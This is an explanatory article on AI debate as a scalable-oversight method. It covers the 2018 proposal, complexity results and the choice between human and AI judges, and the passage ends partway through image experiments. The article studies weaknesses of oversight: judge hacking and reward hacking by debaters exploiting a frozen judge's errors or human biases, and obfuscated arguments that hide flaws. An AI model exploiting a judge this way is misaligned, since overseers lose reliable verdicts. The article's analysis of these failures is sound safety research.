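# Who or what should judge AI debates and other scalable oversight protocols

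## How an AI debate is decided

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue about the answer to a question and a judge decides which side is right. It belongs to scalable oversight, a family of methods that let a less capable supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018. Others have since tried it with people and with language models as judges, and a related line of work uses no separate judge. The choice of judge matters because developers usually use the decision for something beyond the debate. They can use it to train the debaters, rank them or pick the answer that a user receives, and a mistaken decision carries over into any of these uses.

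Much of the training of current AI systems uses a simpler method than debate, in which a person looks at an output and rates it. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper depends on many small decisions, and the instructions leave out some of the requirements. An expert who reads the paper may not notice, for instance, that the agent calculated hundreds of subgroup statistics and then built its analysis around the most surprising one. To rule that out alone, the expert would have to redo much of the project. But a second agent that has gone through the same files could point out the step for the expert to check.

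### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) based its method on the difference between checking a whole answer and settling a dispute about one part of it. Christiano had been looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, and debate "became a variant of that scheme", as Irving later recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

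In the debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each agent plays to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one agent's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could be instructed to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing".

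Debate depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. According to the proposal, this is an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, agents that practise against copies of themselves should learn that honesty is the winning strategy.

The paper illustrates debate with two agents, Alice and Bob, who are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first answer would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate therefore continues after the judge feels sure, and ends when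 one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. An agent loses if it abandons its answer partway through and proposes Hawaii instead. The debate follows a single line of argument and does not list every reason for and against each destination. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors know less than either witness but may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

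Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold such a debate, so the proposal's only machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the picture and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that saw six pixels in all. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not.

### Adding eight numbers

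For a more exact example, suppose a debater claims that 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 6 and 4 add up to 37, when the true sum is 36. The judge does not have time to add all eight numbers but can add two numbers and look up one entry in the list. Whenever the opponent disputes a total, the debater must split the numbers it covers into two halves and give a total for each.

The debater says the first half adds up to 20 and the second to 17. The first figure is right, so the opponent disputes the second. The debater then splits the 17 into 6 for the pair 5 and 1, and 11 for the pair 6 and 4. The opponent disputes the 11. The debater splits it into 6 and 5, and the opponent disputes the 5.

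| Stage | Numbers in dispute | Debater's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 6, 4 | 37 | 36 |
| After one split | 5, 1, 6, 4 | 17 | 16 |
| After two splits | 6, 4 | 11 | 10 |
| After three splits | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The judge looks at the last number in the list, finds a 4 where the debater's figures require a 5, and rules for the opponent. This took three splits instead of eight checks, and along the way the judge confirmed only that 20 + 17 = 37, 6 + 11 = 17, and 6 + 5 = 11.

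The debater could have put the error elsewhere, say by giving 7 and 10 at the second split, but could not have removed it. If both parts of a split were right, their total would be right too, so a false total always leaves at least one false part for the opponent to challenge. A debater who gives parts that do not add up to the disputed figure loses immediately. An honest debater who says 36 is safe, because every challenge ends at a number that is in the list. The saving also grows with the length of the list, and a list of a million numbers needs about twenty splits.

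Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below some limit. One agent states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, the other points to the half where the count is false, and they repeat this on that half until a single number remains for the judge to test. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) applies the halving to the run of a computer program. One debater gives the program's state at the midpoint of whichever stretch the other disputes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for a very large class of problems, the number of checks only has to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

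Arithmetic is an easy case for debate, though, for three reasons. First, the rules require the debater to split a disputed figure. Otherwise the debater could keep repeating "37", and the judge would have to guess based on which side sounded more reliable. Second, the opponent can find the faulty half by adding it up. In longer arguments, the opponent may be sure that something is wrong but unable to say where. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and Li and colleagues call it a major obstacle for the earlier theory. Third, one wrong entry is enough to refute a sum, whereas many real conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence and may still hold without one of them. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They added that this would need testing,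 since people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### The parties and the comparisons

A debater is an AI system, or in some experiments a person, that argues for one side before a judge. The judge is the person, model or rule that decides the debate based on the arguments. This decision, called the verdict, may be about which of two answers is right or whether a single proposed answer is correct.

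Researchers have used both debates that force the two sides to disagree and debates that don't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) mostly used questions with two possible answers and assigned one to each debater, so one side always had to defend a falsehood. The original proposal did not force either debater to lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer argues for its own answer, a critic assesses that answer and may agree or disagree, and the judge rules only on the proposer's answer. A critic that must always object can help the judge only through the content of its objections, whereas one that is free to agree also gives the judge a second opinion.

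To test whether argument between two sides helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues back. In some versions the judge may question the adviser. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a bad case of training on human feedback in which the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that this makes consultancy a weak baseline. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, because it removes only the critic and doesn't weaken the baseline by forcing the adviser to defend wrong answers. A simpler baseline is direct question-answering, in which the judge answers alone.

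All these comparisons need ground truth, the correct answer, which the experimenters know and the judge does not. It comes from an answer key, a set of program tests or a reference solution. Throughout the literature, researchers can therefore measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers, although debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Elasky and colleagues, who tested code and logic puzzles, say it remains a hypothesis that their findings carry over to tasks without such checks.

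### Three uses of a verdict

A verdict can serve as a training reward. The developer runs many debates, rewards each debater according to the outcome, and adjusts the model so that it does more of what won. Irving and colleagues had this use in mind when they proposed debate in 2018. After training, the agent can answer a user's question without a debate. Irving and colleagues also expected that a second model could learn to predict human verdicts and stand in for the judge most of the time, so a person would not have to read every training debate.

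The outcome of a debate can also serve as an evaluation score. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes tournaments in which language models debate benchmark questions and are ranked by the number of debates they win. With Mistral Large as judge, four models won 209, 176, 122 and 93 debates. With GPT-4o as judge, the same four won 215, 191, 126 and 68. The ranking is the same under both judges, but the gap between the last two models doubles from 29 wins under Mistral Large to 58 under GPT-4o.

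The third use of debate is to choose the answer that somebody will act on. The debate runs when the user asks a question, and the verdict determines what the user sees or whether the system blocks a statement as false. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) calls this an inference-time oversight mechanism and distinguishes it from methods that replace or extend training on human feedback.

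The harm a judge's error does depends on how the verdict is used. A wrong verdict on a single answer misleads one user. In a ranking, errors that affect all the models equally may leave the order intact. In training, a model that is rewarded because of an error will produce more of whatever caused it. It also matters which way the judge errs. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

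### From votes to reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how a verdict becomes a number that a training program can use. One model plays both parts. As Alice it solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticises the solution. A smaller model reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The program samples this judgment eight times, independently, and takes the average. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In general, with *k* votes for Alice,

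*r* = *k*/8 for Alice, and 1 − *r* for Bob.

The two rewards always add up to one, so whatever one side gains the other loses, as in the original game.

Averaging several votes makes the signal steadier. If a judge would side with Alice three times out of four, a single vote gives her either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 around the expected 0.75. Averaging eight votes reduces the standard deviation to about 0.15. However, the calculation does not use the correct answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had reference answers but used them only to measure the effects of training. If Alice's answer is wrong and six of the eight votes favour it, she still receives 0.75. Extra samples cannot correct this, because all the votes come from one model and share its blind spots. A panel, meaning several judges whose verdicts are combined by voting or discussion, can help with such errors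 only to the extent that its members make different ones.

The judge in this experiment is frozen, meaning that the developers do not update it while the debaters train. Irving and colleagues also kept their judge fixed, because training it together with the debaters assumes knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. But when the judge stays fixed, debaters can learn its systematic errors. Winning verdicts by exploiting those errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. It is the most relevant form here of reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward without doing the intended task. Human judges are vulnerable to judge hacking too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and used a range of language models as judges. They use the term for AI systems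 that learn to exploit human biases and prior beliefs.

### Discussions without a judge

The word "debate" also covers a different procedure, in which several agents exchange views and then vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the steps. Each agent first answers the question independently. In every later round, each agent sees all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and revises its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the output. No agent has to persuade an outside judge, and in this basic form no agent gains anything by exposing another's mistake.

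Elasky and colleagues call the other kind "judge-mediated debate", a useful name because the literature mixes the two freely. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 designs. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a designated judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combine the two, usually by calling in a judge when the agents fail to agree, and the rest use other arrangements. Majority voting is the most common decision method.

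*Debate or Vote* (2025) shows that when each agent is even slightly more likely to give the correct answer than any other answer, the chance that a majority vote is right approaches certainty as the number of agents grows. But if the agents share a misconception that makes a wrong answer the most likely one, adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. A judge outside the group might catch the error, provided that the judge does not share the misconception and some agent has a reason to point it out.

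### Who or what can judge

People can judge AI debates, as the original proposal intended, but their time is expensive and they have biases. A separate AI model, usually weaker than the debaters, can judge far more debates, but it may make errors that the debaters learn to exploit. The debaters can also decide for themselves by reaching agreement, voting or grading one another's answers. A fixed rule can accept only answers that have an evidence certificate, which is a mechanical check that an answer has support, such as a matching passage in a source or a calculation that runs. A rule can also compute the verdict from an argument graph, a diagram that shows which claims support or attack others.

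## The case for a human judge

The main argument for a human judge is that human judgment is often the standard an answer has to meet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. The text refers to things in the real world, and people have to interpret it, at worst in court. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage of a long document has to be right. In such a document, a passage is right if careful human readers would accept it, and a machine judge could only predict their judgment.

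Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, make a similar argument about values. Human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, so the paper proposes that developers learn them by asking people many questions. People often answer badly because they are biased, lack relevant expertise or cannot do all the necessary reasoning. Irving and Askell therefore aim for the answer a person would give without those limitations, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They hope debate can bring judges closer to it, since a judge can follow and check an argument they could not have come up with.

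This argument works best for contracts, policies and ethical questions. Counting prime numbers, for example, doesn't require a human opinion. Even for contracts, no developer could afford to have experts read every draft that a model produces in training. The proposal is therefore for debaters to narrow the dispute down and for a person to answer only the last question. In the contract example, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

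### Human judgment as an oracle

Theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that answers a question in one step. This oracle is a function *O* that takes a question *z*, written as a string of bits, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, both the debaters and the judge can consult the oracle. A real person answers the judge's queries, while a debater predicts what a person would say, based on what it learned in training. These predictions take no human time, so the amount of human time needed for training depends only on how often the judge consults the oracle.

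The honest debater must win more than half the time against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result then makes a wrong outcome as unlikely as the developer wants. The honest debater must also run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, a constant number of human answers is enough to check any polynomial-time computation. They extend the result to people who do not always give the same answer to the same question by treating each answer as a random draw.

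This result holds only if the debater writes out its reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time and care. Debate can then replace a very long human review with a very short one. The result offers no guarantee for questions that people could not settle even after a very long review.

The second debater matters because human judgment is treated as a black box, or oracle. Classic results in complexity theory show that a weak verifier can check the work of a single, much more powerful prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems fail when the computation includes calls to an oracle, a problem that having two provers compete avoids. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover is sometimes enough. According to Li and colleagues, the paper's protocols work if the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the oracle's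 answers, or if the oracle has a certain algebraic structure. It is hard to see why human judgment would have such a structure, but some arguments may well survive a small fraction of errors. For those arguments, a developer could drop the second debater and still have people answer the final questions.

### What a limited judge can decide

The original complexity result predates the oracle model. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program *H* and asked which problems debate could solve with such a judge.

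If the judge works alone, it can solve the problems in the class P, those with a polynomial-time solution. If one agent supplies an answer for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. A large sudoku is an example, since a completed grid is much easier to check than to find. If an opponent may then reply, the judge can handle problems one level harder, and each further turn adds a level. In a debate about question *q*, Alice has a winning strategy when

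there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … with *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Here *x*₀ and *x*₂ are Alice's statements and *x*₁ is Bob's. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE when both sides play optimally.

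Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a position is winning. But if two perfect players continue from that position, the novice only needs to check that the moves are legal and count the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". Real debates differ greatly from the one in the theorem, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is a program that always carries out its checks correctly. Human judges make mistakes even on simple steps. In one of the paper's examples, the debaters dispute a proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Both debaters accept that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can conclude that the free functor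 is unique without knowing what any of these words mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and said that only experiments could show whether people are good enough at judging this way. Later experiments have measured how accurately people judge debates, with mixed results.

### How much the judge has to read

The PSPACE result leaves open how much of a debate the judge has to read, which determines how much human work is needed. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a measure of this called debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no function *f* of an *n*-bit input, the debate query complexity, DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict. The transcript may be very long, because only the bits the judge reads count.

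The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) }.

The class on the left extends PSPACE by letting the computer also use a polynomial-length piece of advice that depends only on the input's length. The theorem means that whenever an efficient debate can decide a problem, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

The proof uses cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of *s* logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and three more bits for its output and two inputs. This comes to about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion. Some problems in PSPACE may have no circuit of manageable size. For these,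 the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out the judge's calculation for Bob to check in the same way.

The judge cannot read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. The value of each bit determines which of two bits the judge reads next, so a judge who reads 19 bits per debate can read at most 524,287 different positions across all possible debates. With a million-bit input, some bits could not affect the verdict even though the right answer depends on them, so the judge must read at least 20. If the judge may be wrong no more than a third of the time, choosing at random what to read reduces this minimum by at most about three bits.

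Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is the lower bound. The number of queries their method uses also depends on the size of the circuit. The trillion-gate example requires 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

These numbers are encouraging for human judges, but the proof assumes that Bob can always find the faulty gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power, and they do not yet know how questions about human values would affect the count. The last step in the proof is to check a single logic gate, which a machine can do better than a person. The theorem shows that debate can make the last question very small, but whether a person should answer it depends on whether it still calls for human judgment.

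### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the obfuscated arguments problem, in which Bob is sure that something is wrong with Alice's argument but cannot say where. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of the smaller claims to debate next.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the sound papers in the field support it. There are 99 papers, and she says that 66 of them are sound and support the assumption. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Bob does not need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false one.

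If Alice had instead said that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object to an argument this fragile, and Alice then loses the debate even if she was right about all 50 papers. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural because, when each step depends on fuzzy human judgment, people should be suspicious of an argument that fails if one step is wrong.

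The number *ρ*, called fractional block sensitivity, measures this sensitivity. It is about 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers, which corresponds to Bob's one in four chance. For an argument that needs all *n* of its steps to be true, *ρ* equals *n*. If the debate goes down *d* levels before a person judges the final claim, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times would raise the chance of catching the error to 99% and require at most 293 human judgments. Checking every claim at the bottom would require 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

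An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, could handle the same class of problems, but it guaranteed correct results only on average over many questions. Bob's winning strategy could also depend on Alice's in complicated ways. The new guarantee applies to each question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

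They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ queries, so no such protocol can do much better. To improve on this, designers would have to know something about how people reach their judgments. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but leave open that some weaker assumption about it might help.

The protocol also assumes that everyone agrees on how the smaller claims combine. Counting papers can give the wrong answer even if every paper has been described correctly, for example because 40 of them used the same flawed dataset. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this as a general problem for debate, which has no good way yet to add up correlated evidence. A human judge could account for the shared dataset, but only if a debater had a reason to bring it up and the rules allowed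 the judge to consider it.

### What the judge should reward

The protocols above specify exactly when each side wins. A person judging a debate in ordinary language also needs a rule for deciding who wins, but the obvious rules have problems.

The simplest rule is that judges report which answer they now believe. In the earlier example, eight numbers add up to 36, and the judge can only add two numbers at a time. One debater says 36 and splits it into 20 for the first half and 16 for the second. The other says 37 and refuses to explain. The judge cannot check either half, so the split may not change the judge's mind. In that case, the honest debater gets no credit for a move that would eventually settle the question. Early in training, when neither debater is reliable, this rule gives them little reason to learn to split sums.

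The same rule can also fail late in training. If the first debater to answer is almost always right, the judge learns to trust it and gives little weight to the second debater's objections. The first debater then has less reason to stay honest.

Alternatively, the judge could rule against whichever side is caught in a falsehood. This rewards exposing lies, but the winner may also be wrong. If one debater says 37 and the other says 38, the second can win by finding an error in the first one's figures. Irving and colleagues accepted this drawback and suggested that judges punish misleading statements even when the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. The rule also favours debaters who say as little as possible, because each figure they give can be attacked. Treating every unanswered statement as true would be worse, since the last speaker could then say anything.

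One possible solution is to tell judges what to assume about statements that nobody challenges. In the final round, the judge makes a best guess. With *N* + 1 rounds left, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended every unchallenged statement in a debate of *N* rounds. If one side challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement, and whoever wins there wins the whole debate. Under this rule, the debater who splits 36 into 20 and 16 beats the one who neither challenges the split nor justifies 37. But the assumption is false early in training, when debaters cannot yet defend much. It is also unclear how much a judge should conclude from knowing that a statement would survive *N* rounds.

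Another solution keeps the honest report but changes the debate. The developer asks only yes-or-no questions and assigns each debater a side, so the judge has no reason to trust whoever speaks first. Training the debaters on human debates first makes the early verdicts more informative. But the best answer to many questions is "it depends" or "both are wrong", and debates on them could get stuck on what the question means. This version is also less ambitious. It could help people reach answers they can fully understand but would not have found themselves, whereas the rule about unchallenged statements is meant for arguments too large for anyone to read in full.

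The more ambitious version is demanding because the judge must apply a rule about unchallenged statements even where it conflicts with what they believe. Irving and colleagues foresaw a related difficulty. If Bob makes two points and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, Bob should lose, but the judge may still be tempted to side with him because of the stronger one.

### Studying the judges

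Whether people can judge in this way is a question for psychology as much as for computer science. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier, because a strong judge can use the debaters' arguments to correct their own biases, while a weak judge may accept whatever reinforces them. This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, though they stress that this is only an intuition and that the threshold may vary by question.

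Because language models could not yet debate in 2019, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge. In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who could interact with them only a little. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a question about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout. The judge and several other people who read the transcript identified the honest expert. Two debates prove little, but they suggest that a judge's mistakes can come from the format as well as from the judge.

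Irving and Askell also compare judging to forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find or train "superjudges" in the same way. One of their questions is whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others. This matters because debate is meant for questions on which nobody can test the judges.

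*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, applies many of these ideas to the problem of combining ratings from people who know less than the model they are judging, so that the model still learns to behave well. These raters may have help from weaker AI systems. The agenda includes experiments on giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's ratings and letting raters discuss a case before they decide. It also covers how long raters should think. In theory, they should decide quickly on very easy and very hard cases and save their time for those in between. The agenda also proposes testing whether small changes in the input to a debate change the outcome, which would show whether real debates have the kind of stability that Li and colleagues assume.

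Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, go further and argue that alignment is largely a problem about people. Developers depend on human judgments at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system, so replacing the judge in a debate would not remove that dependence. They name five bottlenecks:

- biased and context-sensitive judgment
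- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- verification that requires expertise the supervisor lacks

Debate mainly addresses the last of these, and it may also save attention. It helps much less with contested values. Two careful people can read the same contract clause, hear the same arguments and still disagree about whether the clause is fair. The oracle model can't represent such disagreement, because it assumes either one correct human answer or random variation around it. A developer would have to decide whose judgment counts before using human judges on such questions.

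### Cost and speed

The most practical objection to human judges is that they are too few and too slow. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. In the quantum computing debate, they asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on the transcript. At 15 minutes each, a million verdicts would take 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 125 people. A large AI company could pay for that, but it would be harder to find that many good judges and to delay training until they reach their verdicts.

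The complexity results address only part of this objection. They show that human effort per debate can stay small as the task gets harder, but training requires a large number of debates.

The usual answer is the model Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, which learns to predict human verdicts. They expected it to work because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor could be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data. Developers could check it by showing the same debates to people. In the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two models still debate each new task after training, but no human judges the debate. The system accepts the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw.

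Even so, Irving and colleagues worried that debate might lose out to training methods that need no human input and can run much faster. Using a model to predict the human judge's verdicts narrows that gap, but the model then gives most of the verdicts.

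## The case for a separate, weaker AI judge

If a model will give most of the verdicts anyway, the obvious choice is the developer's previous model. People have already tested and used it, and training the new model does not change it. Kenton and colleagues think AI development could naturally proceed this way, and their debate-training experiment imitates this setup with a smaller Gemini model as judge.

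The number of verdicts needed is by itself a strong reason to use an AI judge. With eight judgments per debate, as in that experiment, and 15 minutes for each, judging a million debates would take about 1,000 people working full time for a year. Human verdicts also tend to arrive late because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, developers usually collect human labels separately from training. The labels then increasingly describe answers that the model no longer gives. An AI judge can rule on each debate as soon as it ends.

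A weaker judge may be good enough because one copy of the new model looks for mistakes in the other copy's work, and this criticism should improve as the model does. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect that, with more capable models, debate will have a better chance of working than remedies that only repair the judge. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, adding a critic improved the verdicts even though the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only one in eight of the abstract puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-2, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve five in eight. A critic did not improve the verdicts for every pair of models, and Carro and colleagues also found mixed effects on AI judges.

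People can then spend their time checking the judge. Suppose they spend 250 hours reading 1,000 randomly chosen debates and disagree with the model's verdict on 10% of them. That estimate is accurate to within about two percentage points. But a rare error that the debaters have not yet learned to exploit would barely affect this estimate. The debates also change as the debaters improve, so people would have to repeat the check throughout training.

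### Degrees of separation

A judge can be separate from the debaters to different degrees. The separation is weakest when one model plays every part with different prompts, because the judge then has the debaters' knowledge and blind spots. A judge with different weights, such as an older or smaller model from the same family, stays the same while the debaters train, but the developer may have built both from similar data. A judge from a different family is likely to have less in common with the debaters. The separation is greatest when another organisation trains and controls the judge, because the people who want the debaters to do well cannot then adjust the judging standard. Even then, the judge and debaters may make the same mistakes, since models from different companies can share errors.

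Most experiments use the weaker kinds of separation between judge and debaters. The debate system in Giovannelli and Kent's *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses OpenAI's o4-mini for both roles. Kenton and colleagues used judges and debaters with different weights from the same model family. Elasky and colleagues did the same in all five of their pairings, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged its successor, Opus 4.6.

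Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested 13 models from five companies as both judges and debaters. Some pairs combined two model families from the same company, such as Google's Gemini and Gemma, and others combined models from competing companies.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is the clearest example of a judge and debaters with different training and owners. The judge was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and the debaters were versions of Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B, so the judge was not the weaker model. The researchers put it at a disadvantage by hiding the short story under debate, except for the passages the debaters quoted. The training was not fully separate, because the researchers fine-tuned both models on material from the same two earlier debate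 studies.

| Separation | Judge | Debaters | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompt | o4-mini | o4-mini | Giovannelli and Kent |
| Different weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Kenton and colleagues |
| Different family, same owner | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 2 27B | One of many pairs in Engels and colleagues |
| Different training and owner | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Arnesen and colleagues |

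### An adjudicator that takes no side

Giovannelli and Kent use the same model for every role but keep the roles strictly separate. Their system is for defeasible questions, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Each debater argues from an assigned outlook, such as empiricism, and keeps a structured record of its claims and evidence, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each. The debaters challenge one another's records and answer the challenges, and an adjudicator rules on every exchange. If the adjudicator upholds a challenge, the defender must weaken part of its record.

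Giovannelli and Kent do not let the adjudicator argue, hold a belief of its own or see which outlook a debater has, because they want its verdicts to depend on the arguments and not on who makes them. They add that language models usually agree too early instead of testing each other's positions when they both produce and evaluate the arguments. They take this claim from earlier work and do not test it themselves, since all their debates have an adjudicator. Hiding the outlooks may also achieve little if the arguments reveal them.

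The adjudicator scores both sides from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics and combines the two scores:

total = *w*ₗ × logic + *w*ₑ × ethics, where *w*ₗ + *w*ₑ = 1.

A side wins the exchange if its total exceeds the other's by at least a set threshold. Otherwise the exchange stays unresolved. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and the defender scores 0.5 for logic and 0.8 for ethics. With equal weights, the challenger's total is 0.60 and the defender's is 0.65, so neither wins. The challenger would win by 0.3 if only logic counted, and the defender would win by 0.4 if only ethics counted.

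In the experiments, an empiricist and a supernaturalist debated whether free will exists, ten times under each of three settings. The empiricist came out ahead when the judge considered only logic, and also when it considered both logic and duty-based ethics. When the judge considered only ethics, the supernaturalist came out ahead with similar arguments. So a judge isn't neutral just because it takes no part in the debate. Someone has to choose the standard it applies, and a question like free will has no known answer that could show which standard was right.

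### Frozen and trained judges

A developer must also decide whether to train the judge, and on what. The simplest option is to freeze an existing model. This requires no new labels and keeps the judging standard the same throughout training, but it leaves the judge's errors in place for the debaters to find.

The second option is to train the judge to predict human verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues did this because the standard GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when they asked it how likely each answer was to be right, which made its probabilities a poor training reward. It also agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was defending the right answer only half the time. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, after which it was more accurate and its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. They then used its confidence in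 a debater's answer as that debater's reward. A developer can therefore train a judge first and freeze it afterwards. However, a judge that predicts human verdicts perfectly also reproduces human mistakes.

Training the judge on known answers avoids copying human mistakes, but it only works for questions whose answers can be established. A developer could train a judge on mathematics and code, where programs can check the results, and then hope that the skill carries over to research or policy.

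A set of image experiments, which extend the pixel game from the 2018 debate proposal, shows how much this choice can matter. The experimenters divided each picture into 36 squares, and the judge, a small image classifier, received four of them. In consultancy, one agent named what the picture showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four to lower the judge's confidence in the first agent's answer. The pictures came from three collections (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects), each with an original and a harder version.

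The agents were quantilizers, which rank the possible moves and pick at random from the best few. The experimenters could vary how strongly an agent optimized against the judge by changing how many moves it picked from, ranging from all of them (random play) to only the best one (perfect play).

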